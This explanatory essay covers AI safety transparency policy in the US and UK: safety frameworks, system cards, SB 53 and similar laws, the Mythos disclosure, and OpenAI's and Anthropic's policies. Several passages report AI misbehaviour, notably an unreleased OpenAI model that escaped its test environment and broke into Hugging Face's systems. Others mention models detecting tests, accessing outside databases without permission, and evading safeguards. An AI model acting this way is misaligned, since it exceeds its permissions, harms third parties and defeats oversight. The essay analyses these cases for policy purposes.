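# Publishing AI Companies' Safety Policies and Test Results: Transparency Policy in the United States and the United Kingdom

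## The documents, the companies and the governments involved

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish two main kinds of safety document. Some are policies for managing severe risks, and others report how a particular model performed in safety tests. Governments in the United States and the United Kingdom have pressed for both since 2023. Britain asks companies to publish them, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring it. The documents focus on rare but very large risks, such as the possibility that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack with little human help, or escape its developer's control. They mostly exclude everyday faults such as wrong answers or rude replies.

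### Models and documents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Britain has no statute on such models and so no exact definition. California defines them by computing power because it needed a threshold that a court could apply. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers foundation models (large models that learn from broad data and can serve many purposes) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. One chip would need about 3,000 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand would need about four months.

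The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. SB 53 therefore lets the California Department of Technology recommend new definitions, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The law also imposes more duties on a "large frontier developer", which has annual revenue above $500 million, than on a smaller one.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models. In *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, published in October 2023, the UK Government said it hoped companies would decide in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify if they find them, and at what level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, they would slow or pause work until better safeguards exist. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, an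 early example, sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" and required stronger security and safeguards for any model that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. California law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which it calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must also cover internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of its models.

Unlike a framework, which covers a whole company, a system card describes one model's capabilities, limits and safety test results. The developer publishes it with the model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, reported that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and had found it ineffective at this. SB 53 requires a similar document, the transparency report, before a developer deploys a new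 frontier model. The report must cover intended uses and restrictions, summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, and describe the role of any outside evaluators. A system card that contains all this can serve as the report.

Many of the results in a system card come from capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. Testers set the model tasks that resemble the dangerous activity, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software, and measure how far it gets. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The communications regulator Ofcom passed on the main finding to operators of essential services in a letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026). The institute had found the model somewhat better at exploiting vulnerabilities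 than any it had assessed before.

An incident report is an account that a developer sends to government after something has gone wrong. The events that count under SB 53, which the law calls critical safety incidents, include:

- tampering with a model that causes serious harm
- a catastrophic risk that comes to pass
- loss of control of a model that leads to injury or major property damage
- a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards.

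The developer has 15 days from discovery to report, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. California exempts these reports from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot read them. The nearest public equivalent is an account a company chooses to publish. In November 2025, for instance, Anthropic described how a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations.

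### Three kinds of disclosure

When a company "discloses" its test results, it may be publishing them, sharing them with a government in confidence, or giving chosen outside testers access to the model. People often treat these as the same thing, but they differ in who learns what and who decides that.

Anyone can read what a company publishes, including rivals, journalists and foreign governments, so publication is the most guarded form of disclosure. The company writes the text, and SB 53 lets it redact parts of its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

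Companies can disclose more to governments in confidence than to the public, because officials can be shown information that would help an attacker or a competitor. The law requires some of this disclosure, such as California's incident reports. In Britain, companies let government scientists examine models before release by agreement, a practice known as pre-deployment testing. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, told Parliament in October 2026 of several weeks of work with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). This work ran from a gathering at Dumfries House in Scotland to talks at the United Nations in New York. The government kept its access, and by then its scientists were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But it has no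 right to this access and must negotiate for it, so a company could presumably end it.

Outside testers are research groups or firms that a developer invites to examine a model, such as the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4. The developer chooses the testers, decides how much they may see, and usually has a say in what they may publish. In Parliament on 30 November 2026, Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. The Prime Minister neither confirmed nor disputed this, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

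Information can pass from one of these channels to another. In the Mythos evaluation, a government body had access to a model and published its findings, which a regulator then included in a warning to the operators of essential services. Each step depended on someone deciding to pass the information on.

### The companies

The developers that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also build large models, and these six were the companies that published safety policies at the British government's request in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, became prominent later.

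Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai release many of their models as "open weights", files that anyone can download and run. A government can test such a model without asking the company, as the American testing body has done with DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Outsiders who want to assess the American companies' closed models depend on what the developer publishes or allows.

### The public bodies

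The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's testing body. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced it in October 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. According to Narayan, it has more than 100 technical staff. AISI is not a regulator, so it cannot require a company to hand over a model or publish anything, and it cannot impose fines.

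AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was responsible for AI policy from 2023 until Andy Burnham's new government broke it up in July 2026. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI itself moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*. A new AI Taskforce, which reports to the Prime Minister, drives overall strategy. Narayan holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as Government Technology reported in *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Dunlop argued that the old department could consider AI alongside other technologies, and that a minister with two departments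 would find coordination harder. AISI's website still names the old department as its parent.

AISI's American counterpart has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest name evidently follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

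The order changed the terminology but not the law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, notes that the new term covers exactly what federal statute already defines as AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both the old and new terms on the websites of several federal departments, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep using the old one. CAISI is still the more familiar name, and it appears on the body's assessments of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2.

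The centre's job is much the same under either name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact with the federal government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, especially in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. Its duties also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is not an aim of AISI's testing work. The centre was active in December 2026, when NIST was inviting comments on its draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. Like AISI, the centre cannot make a company publish.

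The bodies with legal powers belong to the states. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires and must also give the public a way to report incidents. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, gives the oversight role to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

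### Timeline, and where disclosure is compulsory

- **July 2023:** Seven American companies promise the White House that they will publish reports on major new models.
- **October 2023:** Six companies publish safety policies at the British government's request.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- **September 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.
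- **June 2025:** The US government announces that its AI Safety Institute will become CAISI.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, the first state law specifically on the safety of frontier models.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act.
- **July 2026:** Britain moves AI policy and AISI to the Cabinet Office.
- **September 2026:** Trump orders federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".
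- **By November 2026:** Illinois has followed California and New York with its own law, SB 315.
- **November 2026:** Burnham asks AI companies to be transparent and calls for developers to report incidents quickly.

In Britain, disclosure by AI developers is voluntary. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists openness about risks and quick reporting of incidents among four "guardrails" for international agreement, but it only asks companies to adopt them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, would make operators of essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The government has said, in an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page, that the bill does not specifically cover AI companies. Ministers have since begun to consider whether it could help reveal AI incidents and near misses,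 according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

Disclosure is also voluntary at the federal level in the United States. CAISI works by agreement, and the administration has reached an accord with leading technology companies about their responsibilities to the public. Open Magazine reported in *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* that Trump has since set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to build on that accord.

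Only state law requires companies to publish these documents. California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by California's. British officials can also use the frameworks and transparency reports that California requires companies to publish on their websites. But they cannot enforce the duty, and they cannot see the confidential incident reports sent to the state unless California or the company shares them.

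## The argument for making companies publish

The case for compulsory publication has five premises:

1. Developers know things about their models' risks that governments do not.
2. Publication reveals those things at lower cost than detailed safety rules, which go out of date.
3. Somebody able to act on the information, such as a legislator, researcher, customer, investor or insurer, reads and understands it.
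4. Their reaction changes what companies do.
5. Publication does not do more harm than good, for example by revealing dangerous knowledge or trade secrets, or by discouraging candid testing.

The argument needs all five to be true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. There is good evidence that developers know more than governments, but much weaker evidence that readers' reactions change companies' behaviour.

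### The California Report and the evidence dilemma

The fullest official statement of the argument came from California. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three scholars to lead a group to advise the state on regulating frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called the group's approach "trust but verify". The group argued that developers understand the technology best, so the state should let them decide how to manage its risks. Developers should publish what they do, and outsiders should be able to check it with help from independent testers, protected whistleblowers and incident reports. The group thought publication could help hold developers accountable, but would often be insufficient without those checks.

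Supporters start from the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts. Governments that act on thin evidence may impose measures that prove useless, but if they wait for better evidence, they may act too late to prevent harm. Publication looks attractive in either case, because companies lose only some staff time if the risks prove small, while officials get earlier warning and know more about what to regulate if the risks prove large.

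Singer and colleagues' November 2026 Carnegie Endowment study applies this reasoning to SB 53, which they call a critical first step. By then they could cite models that had found unknown software flaws and had got into outside databases without permission. Singer was a lead writer of both the study and the California Report, so the study is not an independent assessment of the report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the report and write the study, has since moved to Anthropic.

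The dilemma is a good reason to prefer publication to doing nothing, but a weaker reason to prefer it to stricter rules, because publishing an account of a danger does not by itself reduce it. The government will still have waited too long if the danger arrives before the evidence has led to a new law.

### What developers know

Bommasani and colleagues support the first premise with history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first compulsory warning on American cigarette packets, in 1966, was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". In 1968 a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's scientists later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the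 public that such projections were speculative.

These cases show that companies can hide what they know, but not how often they do, because the group chose them for having involved concealment. The group says it does not attribute the tobacco and oil companies' motives to AI developers. In its third case, the internet, the warnings were public but the designers did not act on them. Researchers were publishing warnings about insecure computer systems by 1976, yet in 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines in a day.

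For AI itself, the group cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 47% for disclosure about risks, 31% for safeguards and 15% for effects on the wider world. The index measures only what companies publish, so these low scores don't show how much the companies know.

Developers can learn about their models before anyone else, though they may still know little more than outsiders. They use the models for weeks or months before release and keep the records of what went wrong. Before April 2026, for example, nobody outside Anthropic could have known what Mythos could do unless the company told them or gave them access. But the science of testing models is immature, some models can detect when they are being tested, and users keep finding abilities that the developers missed. Bommasani and colleagues accept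 this, and it is one of their reasons for wanting outside testers.

### Publication in place of detailed rules

AI has changed fast enough to make detailed rules risky. In the nine months between the SB 1047 veto and the California Report, developers made large gains by giving models more computing power while they answer questions, instead of relying mainly on more power in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that strong performance needed less computing power than before. A rule that set safeguards by the size of the training run would already have begun to miss dangerous models. (SB 53's own computing threshold has the same weakness.)

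Publication is also fairly cheap, according to Bommasani and colleagues, because companies already produce most of the information for their own use. But it may be cheap mainly because companies are allowed to say so little. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices briefly and in general terms. Its rivals publish much more, and California has no realistic way to make xAI match them.

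Bullock would let a federal agency set a minimum quality for the documents and revise it as the technology changes. That could work, but it would bring back some of the detailed rule-writing that publication was supposed to avoid. Requiring publication therefore avoids the most rule-writing with companies that were willing to explain themselves anyway.

### Whether anyone reads what companies publish

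Governments have used disclosure rules in other fields for decades, and researchers have measured the results. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are the best-known scholars of the subject. Their 2006 article with Elena Fagotto, *The Effectiveness of Regulatory Disclosure Policies*, compared eight American systems, from company accounts to nutrition labels. It concluded that disclosure works only when the information becomes part of the routine decisions of both the people who read it and the organisations that provide it. *Full Disclosure* (2007), a book by Fung, Graham and Weil, cites the colour-coded terrorism alert that the US government introduced in 2002 as one example of failure. The alert told people that the threat had risen but not what to do about it.

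Long documents are especially likely to go unread. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to software sellers' websites and reported in 2014 that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Most of those who opened it read only a small part.

A safety framework or system card is much more like a licence agreement than a label. The system card for Mythos ran to 244 pages, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Customers have no common scale for comparing it with a rival's, and few will read it before choosing a chatbot.

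Supporters of publication answer that a few expert readers are enough. Government scientists, journalists, insurers and rival developers can read a system card and tell others what matters in it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* proposes that companies publish their "safety cases", meaning their reasoned arguments that a model is safe enough, for scientists to criticise, without needing a regulator's approval. This answer is plausible, but it means the benefit depends on a small group having the time and expertise to keep up.

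### Whether companies change

For years, restaurant hygiene grades were the standard example of successful mandatory disclosure. From January 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County had to display a letter grade from their last inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose, that customers responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

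In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the health finding with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Southern California had had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before grading began, so illness would have fallen anyway. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same fall. Ho was later a senior adviser on the California Report.

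Reporting rules for toxic emissions have a more encouraging record. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands, Congress made American factories report their yearly releases of listed chemicals, in what became the Toxics Release Inventory. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the originally listed chemicals fell by about 45%. James Hamilton found in 1995 that reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose shares fell furthest later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

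Part of that improvement may not have been real. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reported figures with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show the large falls that companies had reported.

Disclosure sometimes has no detectable effect. When New York City made chain restaurants post calorie counts in 2008, Brian Elbel and colleagues collected receipts from customers in low-income areas before and after. About 28% of those who noticed the counts said the information had influenced them, but the number of calories people bought did not change.

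Frontier AI resembles the factories more than the restaurants. Diners can avoid illness by avoiding a dirty kitchen, but customers who avoid a risky AI model can still be harmed by what it helps other people do. Bommasani and colleagues concede this, but still expect published and verified safety measures to start a "race to the top" because poor practice would attract scrutiny. They offer no measurements to support this expectation.

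Anthropic made a more modest claim in its letter supporting SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduced. The company warned that without a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. On this view, the law prevents that decline even if customers never read what developers publish.

Publication is most likely to work through pressure from public officials. The Massive Data Institute, at Georgetown University, argues that disclosures matter when regulators use them to order more tests or bring enforcement cases. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, by the lawmaker who wrote New York's law, compares it with the state's rules on data breaches, which require companies to tell the attorney general and affected customers about a breach. The comparison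 is fair, but the breach rules don't rely on disclosure alone, because companies must also meet minimum security standards or face a lawsuit.

Government also set or approved a standard in each of the California Report's three examples of good regulation, which are pesticide controls, building codes and seat belts. American carmakers had to fit seat belts from 1968, not just publish a policy on them, and the report credits the belts with saving more than 8,900 lives a year.

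### Harms from publication

Publishing could help attackers, help competitors, or make companies test less honestly. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised the first two dangers when they asked for changes to SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. In a letter, the groups warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal these summaries, so the law "could unintentionally make us less safe".

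Bommasani and colleagues reply that different kinds of information need different treatment. They say companies can safely publish a general account of a risk, especially if others have already shown that the risk exists, but should first give details of a particular weakness to whoever can fix it. Companies lose nothing by publishing facts that competitors already know, and they can give officials sensitive commercial information in confidence. The group also claims that the industry is not yet at the "Pareto frontier", the point at which it could become more open only by giving up some security or secrecy. If so, companies can still disclose more without giving up much of either.

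The reply works reasonably well for Mythos. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so publishing them all would have been reckless. Anthropic could still tell the public that the model was finding many such flaws, although competitors and attackers also learned from this what was now possible.

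The risk that publication makes testing less candid is harder to rule out. A company that must publish bad results has a reason to avoid looking for them or to describe them vaguely. Aviation has faced a similar problem, and NASA collects safety reports in confidence so that people will be willing to send them. California also grants confidentiality to incident reports and to assessments of the risks of using models internally, but not to the results in transparency reports. No one has measured whether companies now test less thoroughly because they must publish those results.

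### The Mythos disclosure

The Mythos case tests the whole argument, because a company disclosed a danger and a government changed course. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model, published its system card and said it would not release the model to the public. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes how Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access so that they could repair their software.

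The White House had until then opposed most AI regulation. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Within a month of the Mythos announcement, the administration was considering an order on testing models before release. Fortune (2026) attributed this mainly to concern about Mythos. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May.

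David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, then told the president that voluntary testing could in effect become licensing, and Trump postponed the order, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). The version he issued on 2 June asked companies to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of testing and expressly ruled out a compulsory licence, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5, a later Anthropic model of the same class. Bullock writes that this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public.

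Private briefing probably did more than publication to start this shift. Anthropic confirmed to The Hill that it had told senior officials across the government about the model's abilities before any outsider could use it. The officials who pressed for action also had direct contacts in the industry. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, was privately alarmed at how slowly the government was moving. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his worries about the financial system.

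Earlier published warnings had achieved much less. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in a system card that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Around the same time, Google reported in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. The US government did not change its policy after either warning. The comparison with Mythos is imperfect because Mythos was a more capable model, and because Anthropic had given up sales by withholding it, which made its warning more believable than a paragraph in a system card.

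Publication had its clearest effect outside the White House. Bullock says that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wrote that the announcement of Mythos's abilities had led her to support a federal bill on frontier AI. Public knowledge of the model also made the subject hard for other politicians to avoid. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, repeats a remark that "no one cared about AI until Mythos".

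The government's response was much less open than Anthropic's disclosure. It set up a classified testing process. By August, according to the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), it was regularly holding back new models on criteria it had not specified. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that officials should publish the thresholds for such reviews, as they have long done for encryption exports.

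The Mythos case is therefore decent evidence that officials act when they learn of a serious danger. It provides little evidence about the effect of forcing companies to disclose, because a law matters most for companies that would prefer not to, and Anthropic wanted the government to know and had campaigned for disclosure laws.

### Two routes to the same measure

Britain and the American states both settled on publication, for different reasons. Britain had little power to demand more. All six companies that published policies at its request in 2023 were American or American-owned, including Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Parliament could regulate models sold in Britain, but a developer could respond by withholding them or by ending the voluntary access that AISI depends on. Anyone can read a published document, so publication avoids this difficulty.

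British ministers faced a similar evidence dilemma. In his October 2023 speech announcing the institute, Rishi Sunak asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He also said that companies should not mark their own homework. He chose not to rush into regulation and to build a public body that could test models.

Several of the leading companies are based in California, which clearly has the power to regulate them. Its legislators had first tried a much stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have created a state board for frontier models, required safety protocols before training began, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties would have started at up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

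Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill might give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He also wanted a law based on evidence about how AI was developing. SB 53 meets the second objection by collecting evidence. It does little to meet the first, because it keeps the same computing threshold and puts most of its duties on companies with high revenue. The biggest change was a lighter burden on developers, which lawmakers reduced further as SB 53 went through the legislature by removing a requirement for independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In its letter of support, Anthropic contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

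Disclosure often attracts support from people who want different things. Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, has traced how American reformers once promoted transparency to make government stronger, and how it later became popular as a way to avoid other regulation. Both motives were present in California, where some of SB 53's supporters saw it as a foundation for stricter law and others saw it as a substitute. The approach has spread widely, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks in state laws and bills from New York to Michigan.

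### A starting point, and for whom it is too much or too little

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), which is generally wary of regulation, accepts compulsory publication. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and values it for holding developers to their safety commitments. Anthropic made a similar argument in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), presenting publication as an interim step while experts develop agreed standards and tests, a process that could take months or years.

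Some critics think the state laws require too much. The trade groups objected to a fine of up to $1 million for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing, and that one federal statute should replace it. Neither burden looks heavy so far. The maximum fine for one violation is no more than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the three state laws as substantially identical, so a developer can mostly use one set of documents to comply with all three. Compliance would cost more if other states passed laws that differed more.

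Others think publication is too weak a safeguard against risks that the law itself calls catastrophic. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) compares SB 53 with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections, safety committees and continuous monitoring, and concludes that disclosure is not enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough".

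The history of disclosure in other fields supports these critics more than those who fear the burden. Researchers could at least check the Toxics Release Inventory against the government's air monitors, but SB 53 doesn't give California a comparable way to check what AI companies publish.

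## Safety frameworks and what they commit a company to

Most promises in a safety framework are conditional. The company must apply certain safeguards only if its models come close to a danger that the framework names. State law now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but a framework's wording determines how strictly it binds the company. Anyone can check whether a company has kept a promise to publish a report every six months, but a promise to reduce a risk "sufficiently" leaves the company as the only judge of whether it has done so.

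### How a framework works

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all the usual parts, beginning with a choice of risks. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The three subjects that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI removed political persuasion in April 2025 because it did not fit these criteria, and now deals with it through its rules for users.

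Each risk has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives meaningful help to a "novice" with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering or synthesis itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

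OpenAI then runs automated tests before release to see how close a model is to a threshold. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached it. The company can follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. OpenAI makes the final decision by "holistic judgment", which includes considering how reliable the tests are, rather than by the scores alone.

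A model at the High level needs protection against misuse before release, and against theft while OpenAI is developing it. A model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards throughout development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so it promised to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had.

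The people who apply OpenAI's safety framework all work for the company or sit on its board. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework.

OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach but names a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as the one that satisfies California's law. The second document covers smaller disasters than the first, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and adds the risk of harmful manipulation. Its top tiers for biology and cyberattacks match the Preparedness Framework's Critical thresholds almost word for word. However, it does not repeat the promise to halt development, so California would probably find that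 promise harder to enforce. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy.

### Anthropic's policy in detail

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. It sets four thresholds:

- a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons
- a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind
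- people rely so heavily on AI systems, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a catastrophe
- AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself at each threshold and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ greatly, and Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry standard on its own. For the threshold on new biological weapons, it says developers would probably need security close to "SL4", which the think tank RAND defines as enough to resist most attacks by the world's best-equipped hackers. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, called ASL-3, and apply them to more uses of its models.

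The research threshold is the only one of Anthropic's thresholds with numbers. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. To apply this second test, Anthropic would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

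The table sorts some of the policy's main promises by whether an outsider could show that Anthropic had broken them.

| Subject | Operative wording | Could an outsider show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports on risk | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Yes, from the publication dates |
| Changes to the policy | Anthropic will share a new version "prior to or on its effective date" | Yes, by keeping copies |
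| Cuts to public reports | "We will disclose the existence of each redaction" | Only with access to the full report |
| Protection against weapons misuse | "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Partly: testers can try to defeat the filters but cannot inspect the company's security |
| Annual check of procedures | "we will commission a third-party review" | Only if someone publishes the review, which the policy does not require |
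| Outside review of a very capable model | Applies if "we conclude that it crosses the threshold" | No, because Anthropic's own conclusion triggers the duty |
| Whether the benefits justify the risks | Anthropic will explain why "we believe" they do | An outsider could show that the explanation was missing, but not that the belief was insincere |
| Slowing down when ahead of rivals | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | No, because Anthropic judges both its lead and the need |

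Outsiders can check little beyond Anthropic's promises about paperwork. The promises that might stop a dangerous model depend on the company's own judgement, and its chief executive and "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision on whether to go ahead. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. But if their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the decision.

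Anthropic has good reasons for some of this vagueness. A precise rule can lead a company to measure the wrong thing. Early versions of its framework fixed details such as a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the danger level. In 2024 the company replaced these with general requirements, because new research kept making specific methods out of date and nobody could say how large the margin should be. But nearly every such change made it harder for outsiders to prove that Anthropic had broken a commitment.

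Even a vague policy can give others more power over the company. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. So Anthropic's leaders can no longer avoid a review simply by deciding that a model falls below the threshold for one.

### OpenAI's promise to halt development

Two events in the summer of 2026 tested OpenAI's promise to halt. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early evidence that its next major model, Astra, might be its first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

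Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and many projects involving Astra were still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, with stronger protections against harmful hacking, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

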